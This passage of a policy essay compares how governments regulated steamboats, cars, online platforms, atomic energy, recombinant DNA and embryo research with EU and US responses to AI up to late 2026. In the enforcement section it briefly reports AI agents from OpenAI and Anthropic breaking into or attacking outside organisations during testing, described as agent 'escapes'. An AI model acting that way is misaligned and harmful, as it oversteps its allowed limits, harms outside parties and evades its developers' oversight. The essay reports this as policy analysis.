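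None of this answers the question for AI, because rules for frontier models would be controversial and expensive, and Pierce admits that nobody had systematically studied such high-stakes rules.

### Delay as a political choice

The main rival explanation to ossification is that agencies move at the speed politicians want. The Bureau of Mines at least tripled its output when Congress cared about miners. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued far more rules after the Endangered Species Act of 1973, and its average rose by over 170 per cent between the Yackees' two periods. The Bureau of Indian Affairs worked under the same courts and White House, but its proposals fell by 28 per cent as Congress lost interest and the bureau's budget shrank. *Handmaidens of the legislature*, a later study of 348 laws that gave Interior power to make rules, also links the timing of rules to what Congress asked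 for.

Agency officials make choices of this kind too. The Food and Drug Administration took more than ten years, and nearly 8,000 pages of hearings, to settle how many peanuts peanut butter must contain. The hearings were cumbersome, but the rule also took so long partly because the agency's staff didn't think it was important. At the Department of the Interior, rule writers called the legal office a "black hole" where drafts disappeared for months or years, because its lawyers put lawsuits first. More lawyers would have helped, without any change to administrative law.

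Delay in Congress is sometimes an explicit choice. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Simpler procedures alone would not persuade someone with that view to pass a law.

A lack of political will can't explain every delay, though. The Yackees counted how often members of Congress mention an agency, which is a rough measure of what members want from it. The two explanations also overlap, because politicians choose the procedures and may make them slow on purpose. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins and his colleagues argued in 1989 that procedures force agencies to move slowly and in public, which gives politicians time to step in before anything changes.

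### Regulatory debt

While a new law is stuck, officials use the laws they have. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare this to "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that get software out on time but make every later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government regulates new technologies with laws it wrote for other purposes and industries.

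Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended that people should be able to see and correct records about themselves, and that organizations should use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. For businesses it passed narrower laws, often after a scandal. It protected video rental records in 1988 because a reporter had obtained those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. When the internet became commercial in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. AI companies now train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, so a law that covers only the models doesn't fix the older gap in privacy law.

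Agencies can act quickly by applying an old law to a new problem. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, and outsiders had little chance to see or challenge what was agreed. Such quick responses may also weaken the pressure to pass a law written for AI. Relying on old statutes has also become riskier since *Loper Bright*, because a judge can reject an agency's reading years after companies have adjusted to it.

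Some old laws fit new technology well, as theft law does in Moor's example of the stolen computers. The comparison with debt applies when the old law leaves out most of the problem, as with privacy. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that could deal with AI and the markets around it, but the bill to create it would have to get past the same veto players as any other bill.

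### The defence of delay

Some people think slow government is mostly a good thing. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He thinks rules that guard against hypothetical worst cases also prevent benefits that nobody has foreseen. R Street has suggested that Congress adopt a "learning period moratorium" to limit new federal and state mandates on AI.

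The International Center for Law & Economics makes a related case for waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals, which would let companies use AI while agencies gather data. It points to the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred regulators for eight years from making most safety rules for people who fly on private spacecraft. Regulators could still make rules about designs or practices that had already led to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Congress has since extended the period several times, so a pause for learning can last much longer than planned.

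Slow procedures can also improve a rule. Some Interior regulators told the Yackees that public comments occasionally contained useful ideas, and the law professor Mark Seidenfeld argued that the prospect of judicial review makes agencies think their policies through. But a slow process delays good rules as well as bad ones. The delay helps separate them only if someone learns something in the meantime, and AI companies hold much of the relevant information. A moratorium that also blocked reporting duties would therefore prevent much of the learning that could justify the delay.

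Waiting also closes off options, so even people who want few rules can lose by it. US states have passed their own AI laws while Congress has not acted, and Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told an audience in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" to replace them with one federal standard. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that other analysts at the event feared a patchwork of state rules.

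### Telling the explanations apart

If procedure causes the delay, rules that go through extra steps should take longer than equally important rules that skip them. In an earlier study of rules from 1983 to 2006, the Yackees found no significant difference in how long the two groups took after being proposed. But agencies may have worked harder on the rules with extra steps, since politicians tend to attach those steps to the rules they care about. A better study would look only at high-stakes rules and measure the time from when the agency begins work.

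*Loper Bright* provides another test of whether fear of the courts slows agencies down. If it does, agencies that rely on old and ambiguous statutes should have slowed more since the decision in June 2024 than those with clear instructions from Congress. A new administration with a deregulatory agenda took office seven months later, so researchers would have to compare agencies under the same president. If the speed of rulemaking instead rises and falls with disasters, elections and budgets while the procedures stay the same, as it did at the Bureau of Mines, politics is the better explanation.

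Thierer's view is harder to check. It implies that rules made after a long wait should need fewer corrections, and that places that waited should have suffered no more harm than places that acted early. Researchers can count corrections, but to compare the harm they would have to estimate how much harm an early rule prevented and how many useful products it kept off the market.

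## How did regulators catch up with earlier fast technologies?

We can't observe what an earlier law would have done, but we can compare technologies that governments regulated late with others that they regulated early. Steamboats, cars and online platforms had many users before an effective law applied to them. Atomic energy, recombinant DNA and research on human embryos came under rules while few people worked with them.

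### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on western rivers over the next three decades. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state.

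Congress took much longer to act. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, gives three reasons: steamboat owners resisted regulation, experts disagreed about why boilers exploded, and many members doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property.

There was serious disagreement about why boilers exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a popular theory that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then blew up. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers learned of this, because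 the Institute published the report only in its own journal and in 500 separate copies. A government report summarising the findings had a print run of 10,000, but it did not come out until 1849.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and by July Congress had passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Judges appointed inspectors when owners asked for them, and owners paid the inspectors five dollars a visit. The inspector certified whether in his opinion the boiler was sound, but the Act set no test. Congress also misjudged the danger. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. The Act required crews to open the safety valve at every stop,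 which released steam but did not refill the boiler.

The amending Act of August 1852 corrected most of this. Inspectors now had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure, which for high-pressure boilers meant one and a half times the level allowed in service. Owners had to supply the boilers with enough water whether or not the boat was moving. The government took over paying the inspectors, as western owners had wanted. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots.

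Langlois and colleagues checked whether either law worked, using explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers. The rate had already fallen by 80 per cent before the 1852 Act, from an average of about 0.044 in the late 1820s to 0.009 from 1847 to 1851. It averaged 0.002 from 1853 to 1860. After allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, their model implies that explosions per mile fell by about two-thirds after the 1852 Act, but it shows no detectable effect from the 1838 Act.

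The model may slightly overstate the 1852 Act's effect, because better pumps and water gauges were spreading at about the same time and only eight years of its data come from after the law. But a break in 1852 fits the data better than a break two years earlier or later, which is hard to explain if the law had no effect.

The data of Langlois and colleagues also imply that explosions killed about 1,550 people on western rivers from 1839 to 1852, between the weak law and the effective one. If a law as good as the later one had applied throughout and cut deaths by two-thirds, it would have saved about 1,000 of them. That estimate is probably high, since some of the safety equipment only became practical around 1850. But pressure tests could have started earlier, since a Philadelphia committee had recommended testing boilers in 1817.

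Even the effective law contained mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury introduced a patent safety device that the boats' engineers rejected, and the inspectors had dropped it by the early 1860s. The agency Congress had created could abandon a bad requirement and keep the rest.

### Cars

Cars had rules almost from the start. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit in 1901, seven years before the Model T went on sale. By 1913 motor vehicles were killing 4,200 Americans a year, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. In 1924 Washington hosted a national conference on street and highway safety, the earliest that the U.S. Department of Transportation lists. But for another four decades the federal government set no safety standards for the design of cars sold to the public.

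In *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, Johnson (1966) announced vehicle safety standards and said that more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century. He also admitted that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft shoulders, drunk drivers or deer caused more accidents. Over half a century of crashes had produced little usable evidence, because the states collected it piecemeal and nobody was responsible for combining it.

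Safety campaigns had mostly tried to improve drivers and roads. William Haddon, the doctor Johnson chose to run the new safety agency, treated crashes as a public health problem. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* describes how he examined the person, the vehicle and the road before, during and after a crash. This made it easier to see that a steering column could kill a driver no matter who had caused the crash. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had made a similar case to the public in November 1965, and according to the University of Delaware's account of the 1966 law, the book fuelled calls for Congress to act. The big four American car makers initially resisted.

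The first federal vehicle safety standards took effect on 1 January 1968. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* estimates how many more people would have died each year if cars had kept their 1960 equipment and nobody had worn a seat belt. The number rises from 816 in 1968 to about 4,000 in 1978 and more than 27,000 in 2012. The total for the first ten years is roughly 22,500, which gives some idea of how many deaths each decade of delay had caused.

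Seat belts did little when people didn't use them, and in 1981 only about 11 per cent of people wore them. States began to require belt use in 1984, and by 1988 the number of lives saved each year had more than doubled. The federal standards therefore had most of their effect only after states passed laws of their own.

As with steamboats, cars were becoming safer before the law took effect. A comparison table in Langlois and colleagues shows that deaths per vehicle-mile fell by 70 per cent between the mid-1920s and 1967, or nearly 3 per cent a year, and then by 3.6 per cent a year over the next twenty years. The decline sped up modestly once the standards were in place, but better roads, emergency care and drink-driving laws account for part of that. Kahane's estimates are still informative because they cover only vehicle equipment and are based on comparing models built just before and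 just after a change.

The historian Lee Vinsel disputes that regulation held the car back. In *Moving Violations*, he argues that rules on safety, emissions and fuel economy brought scientists and engineers together and encouraged new designs (summarised in Legal History Blog, 2020). If he is right, delaying regulation had fewer benefits to weigh against the deaths.

### Personal data on online platforms

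Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and passed a billion users in 2012. The European Union had a general law on personal data, a 1995 directive that predated social networks. In 2010 the European Commission acknowledged that the directive was under strain, and in January 2012 it proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Members of the European Parliament submitted nearly 4,000 amendments. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare, so it applied from May 2018.

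Two months before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The British regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, which would have been well over a billion dollars for Facebook.

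Nobody has a figure for the harm the delay caused. People whose data leaks usually don't find out what anyone did with it, so there is no equivalent of a count of explosions. It is also harder to say that the GDPR worked. Regulators have imposed large fines, including €1.2 billion on Facebook's parent company Meta in 2023, but several of the specialists Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 thought enforcement was weak. The law also had drawbacks. The economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel estimated in 2022 that it led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

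In the United States the equivalent step still hasn't happened. Congress has debated several general privacy bills and passed none.

### Atomic energy

The American public learned of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, when one destroyed Hiroshima. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year later, on 1 August 1946. The law gave the new, civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of nearly all fissionable material in the country and banned private patents on atomic weapons. It also created a category of secret information, "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons and the production of their fuel, regardless of who had developed the information.

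Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 quickly despite a real dispute. The War Department wanted a law giving the armed forces a large role, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against it. Senator Brien McMahon held hearings and introduced a rival bill in December 1945, which became the basis of the Act. But neither side had to take anything away from an established industry, because the government had paid for the laboratories and already owned the factories and the uranium they processed. The dispute was about which officials should run them.

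The United States controlled much less abroad, and its attempt at regulation there failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. Negotiations deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not enter into force until 1970, by which time five countries had them.

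The quickly passed domestic law also had a flaw that took decades to fix. It made the Commission responsible for both promoting atomic energy and protecting people from it. During the 1950s, the Commission assured people living near its Nevada test site that fallout posed little danger. Congress split up the Commission in 1974 and began to compensate people downwind of the tests in 1990. By the standards set out earlier, the Act did very well on timeliness but badly on correction.

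### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly simple way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

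In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this agreement into guidelines. The guidelines assigned experiments to safety levels, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and required weakened bacteria for the riskier ones.

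A laboratory that ignored the NIH guidelines could lose its grants, while companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered making the guidelines law in 1977 and 1978 but passed nothing, and the strongest binding rules came from towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts. NIH began relaxing its requirements in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most experiments were safe. This correction was easy because the agency could revise its own guidelines without a vote in Congress.

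Nobody has documented an accident of the kind the 1974 letter warned about. It is hard to know how much the precautions helped, because the record would look the same if the danger had always been tiny. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright criticises the scientists for defining the problem narrowly, as one of laboratory safety. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a large programme to make them with the new techniques. The participants reached agreement more easily because they avoided the most difficult uses of the technology.

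### Human embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF produced more embryos than doctors could transfer to the womb, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. No British law covered this research. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise, and it reported in July 1984.

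People disagreed about whether an early embryo deserved the same protection as a person, and no experiment could settle that. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. The majority recommended that a public authority license the research, and that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of where the body will form. Until then, an embryo can split into twins. The report conceded that biology doesn't single out one decisive stage, but argued that a precise limit was necessary to calm public anxiety.

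A limit in days had practical advantages. An inspector could check it from a laboratory's records, and members of parliament could understand it without agreeing on when a person begins to exist. It also barely restricted scientists at the time, since nobody could grow embryos for anywhere near 14 days until research groups came close in 2016.

Parliament was at first inclined to ban the research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell to do so, but opponents used parliamentary procedure to stop it from becoming law. Doctors' and scientists' organisations then set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied the Warnock rules in the meantime.

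Some scientists and the voluntary authority also began to call the embryo before 14 days a "pre-embryo". They argued that the embryo proper does not yet exist at that stage, because most of the cells go on to form the placenta and other supporting tissue. Critics saw the new term as an attempt to win a moral argument by changing a word. David Davies, who had served on Warnock's committee and did not oppose research, made this complaint in *Nature* in 1986.

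In 1987 the government published two versions of the main clause, one banning research and one allowing it under licence, and promised members a free vote. The 14-day limit had turned an argument about the moral status of embryos into a choice between two texts. The term "pre-embryo" probably mattered less. It gave supporters a short name for what they wanted to permit, but the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 doesn't use it. The Act forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, or after 14 days at the latest. The Commons approved research by 364 votes to 193. Days earlier, doctors in London had announced pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease, so members could also see what research might offer.

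### How long the responses took

In the table, a rule "worked" if it visibly changed what people did. For data protection and embryo research, this is a weaker standard than a measured fall in deaths.

| Technology | First wide use | Serious harm recognised | First binding rule | First rule that worked | Known toll of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1820s | 1816 | 1826 (states), 1838 (federal) | 1852 | about 1,550 deaths on western rivers, 1839–1852, perhaps 1,000 avoidable |
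| Cars | 1920s | by 1924 | 1901 (state speed limit) | 1968 | over 1.5 million road deaths by 1966, an unknown share avoidable |
| Personal data on platforms | late 2000s | about 2010 | 1995 (EU, before the platforms) | 2018 in the EU, in part; no general US law | not measured |
| Atomic energy | 1945 (first military use) | 1945 | 1946 | 1946 in the US; 1970 by treaty | fallout victims, disputed number |
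| Recombinant DNA | 1973 (first laboratories) | none confirmed; feared from 1971 | 1976 (condition of NIH funding) | 1976 | none known |
| Embryo research in Britain | 1978 (first birth) | disputed; inquiry from 1982 | 1990 | 1990 | none agreed |

Some of the "early" responses still took years. Britain took six years and three months to get from the Warnock report to the Act, and the EU took six years and four months from proposing the GDPR to applying it. Delay does more harm when use is growing fast. A few clinics were doing research under voluntary rules while Parliament waited, whereas Facebook alone went from under a billion users to over two billion during the EU's delay. Steamboat travel more than tripled between the two federal Acts.

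Four of the six technologies also had a binding rule well before they had one that worked, or before the rule covered their most important use. The date of the first statute can therefore make regulation look faster than it was, by suggesting that cars had rules within a few years and that Congress dealt with boilers in 1838.

### What went with early action

Five conditions look as if they could explain why some responses came early.

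| | Few actors | State controls a key input | Visible disaster | Experts agree | Clear line for a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | yes | yes | yes | on the danger | yes: fissionable material |
| Recombinant DNA | yes | partly, through grants | no | mostly | yes: types of experiment |
| Embryo research | yes | no | no | on biology only | yes: 14 days |
| Steamboats | no | no | many | not until the 1840s | not until 1852 |
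| Cars | few makers, many drivers | no | daily deaths | no | not until the 1960s |
| Platforms | few large firms, many users | no | only in 2018 | no | no |

The number of disasters is a poor guide to whether a technology was regulated early or late. Steamboats had more disasters than any other technology here, yet Congress took 22 years to respond to the explosions with even a weak law. Disasters did affect when legislators voted. The House refused to pass the Senate's steamboat bill in early 1838, then changed its mind after the *Moselle* exploded. But the bill that was ready at the time contained no proper test for boilers, so legislators voted quickly on an inadequate text.

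State control of a key input explains the speed of the Atomic Energy Act and much of the success of the NIH guidelines. The limits of that control help explain where they stopped working. The United States owned its own uranium but had no power over Soviet uranium, and NIH could not withhold grants from companies that had none. Britain regulated IVF without such control, since the IVF pioneers had carried on with private money after its Medical Research Council refused to fund them in 1971.

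Having few actors helped only when there were also few users. Four companies made most American cars in 1966, and a handful of platforms held most of Europe's social media data, but millions of people and businesses already depended on those cars and platforms. In the early cases, regulation would have changed almost nobody's livelihood or daily routine. Collingridge's account of entrenchment fits this pattern well and may explain more than any of the five conditions in the table.

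Experts needed to agree only on enough facts for a legislator to know what a rule would do. Atomic scientists split over international control and the Warnock committee split over ethics, but both groups agreed on the facts legislators needed. Steamboat engineers did not have that agreement while many of them blamed hydrogen for boiler explosions.

A clear line is the condition that best fits the cases. All three early rules had one, and the steamboat law began to work when Congress replaced an inspector's opinion with a pressure test. But the line may be as much a result of early action as a reason for it, because governments that intend to act may set people to work looking for one. Warnock's committee invented the 14-day limit, and the NIH levels came out of Asilomar.

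### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to establish a general rule. A condition that has no influence but holds in three of the six has a one in twenty chance of matching the three early cases by luck. With five independent conditions like this, the chance that at least one matches is about 23 per cent. The true chance of a false match is higher, because whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended. For example, it is debatable whether car makers count as "few actors", and the answer changes the result.

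The cases here are also skewed toward technologies that caused disasters or provoked famous debates, because those are the ones historians write about. Technologies that people feared but nobody regulated, and that turned out to cause no harm, leave few records. Nanotechnology, which the United States left without a law of its own, may be one. A fair test of early regulation would include such cases and count the effort that regulating them would have wasted.

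Some early rules were bad. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament removed the main restrictions for light vehicles in 1896. The law was in place long before cars were common and its limits were clear, but hardly anyone would now call it a success. Clear limits make a law easier to pass and enforce, whether or not it is sensible.

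AI differs from all six technologies in ways that weaken the early cases as a guide. Private companies pay for the most advanced models, so governments neither own the laboratories, as they did in 1946, nor award the grants, as NIH did in 1976. The specialised chips that companies use to train models are the closest equivalent to uranium, because few firms can make them and large training runs need many. But a finished model is a computer file. Someone who obtains it can copy it in hours and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, whereas every new steamboat needed another boiler, which an inspector could examine.

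AI also has many uses. The 14-day limit worked because all embryo researchers had to stop at the same stage of the same biological process, and the pressure test worked because boilers fail in a limited number of ways. No single measurement can serve as the test for a system that can write a school essay in one conversation and look for security flaws in a bank's software in the next. Legislators may find workable limits for particular activities, such as training a very large model or selling a medical device that contains one. For AI in general, the late cases seem the closer match, because hundreds of millions of people already use it.

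## How have governments responded to AI since 2021?

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This was early compared with the laws on steamboats and cars, but most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. China had binding rules for chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 the US government got two of the most advanced models taken offline within a day, although Congress has not passed a law on frontier models.

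### Drafting the EU AI Act

The EU had little trouble with noticing, the first of the five steps. The Commission had set out its concerns about AI in a white paper in February 2020. The EU did worse at describing what it wanted to regulate. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most other systems got light duties or none.

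That approach works for a program built to screen applicants. But the same language model can screen applicants and write advertisements, and its developer may not know which customers use it for which task. The drafters left out such models even though OpenAI had been offering one, GPT-3, to selected developers since mid-2020.

In late 2021, EU governments began working on rules for general-purpose systems, which the draft AI Act had omitted. Ministers agreed their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, but mostly left the Commission to work out the duties for these systems later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead, and negotiators settled in December. Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose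 model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

The EU's slowness probably improved the AI Act, though only by luck, since nobody had planned to wait for ChatGPT. If the EU had finished in two years, it would have adopted the Act around April 2023, before Parliament had agreed its position on models like the one behind ChatGPT. It might then have spent the following years amending a law that hardly mentioned the most debated technology.

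### Why the high-risk rules are late

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the law firm CMS, the main stages are the bans from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the high-risk duties from August 2026.

The EU did not meet the last of these dates because of problems with the fourth step, implementation. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them suitably accurate and secure, but leaves the details to technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce these by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Many national governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that both delays had made compliance more burdensome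 than expected.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and national governments followed on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Companies had therefore spent months preparing for the original deadline, because they expected a delay but couldn't safely count on it.

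The EU AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, will apply from 2 August 2028. The Act's main protections for people whom recruitment software treats unfairly will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

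The dates could slip again. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission wanted the duties to begin once standards were available, but that the final law sets fixed dates regardless of whether the standards are ready. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but if the standards bodies are late a second time, legislators will face the same choice between enforcing duties that companies can't easily interpret and postponing them.

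The Omnibus also shows that the EU can add a rule quickly. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, because the use of such systems had spread since the EU adopted the original Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January, so companies have to comply without final guidance.

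### The first test of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

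OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July, about three weeks before those powers began. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. In October, and again on 6 November, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

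Nobody has yet tested whether the Act covers these attacks. It contains exemptions for research, and according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

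The official's reading is sensible as policy, but it is less clear that a court would accept it. The exemption suits products that developers test safely and then sell, whereas in July the testing itself caused the harm. This is close to what Moor called a conceptual muddle, since "placing on the market" used to be a good marker of when a product starts to endanger outsiders, but it no longer works for AI agents.

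Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Until then, it had officially only asked for information. Even a formal case would depend heavily on what the companies say about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

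On timeliness, the EU had duties in place before the July attacks but no power to enforce them. The late addition of general-purpose models greatly improved the Act's fit, though the Act may still not cover an accident during testing. The EU's record on correction is mixed. It passed the Omnibus in eight months, but the largest change was further delay.

### Congress and the White House

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. One provision used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the rules had been in a statute, repealing them would have required a vote in both chambers of Congress.

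Congress came closest to a major decision on AI in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The senators agreed only that states should keep their powers, and they set no federal standard. In December 2025 Trump tried to restrain the states with an executive order, but such an order can't repeal a state law. It mainly told federal officials to challenge state laws in court and to use funding to pressure states.

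By September 2026, members of Congress had proposed many AI bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several with sponsors from both parties. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" in powerful models. The broadest bill was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would require large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among safety advocates and some Democrats. None of the bills had enough support to pass. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections, and probably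 in the weeks after.

On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to a meeting. Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord was reached quickly because it left out almost everything that would have needed a vote. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company that breaks its promise may face embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but the accord creates no duty that a court could enforce.

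The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of Congress, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These majorities are large by recent standards, but Senate Republicans and Trump can still block most bills. Democrats need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. If every member votes, overriding a Trump veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is eleven more senators and up to 31 more representatives than Democrats have.

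Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its rules and would make companies report more incidents. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version may please more Democrats but lose Republicans whose votes it needs, so the larger majority doesn't necessarily make a law more likely. Lawmakers also haven't decided whether to create a new committee for AI, and some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

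More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to assess incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Nat Purser, who works for a group that favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she is more hopeful about federal rules than she was a year ago, partly because state laws are putting pressure on Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for safety legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

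Congress has done badly so far by all three standards, because it has passed no rule that could be timely, fit the technology or be corrected.

### What the states did instead

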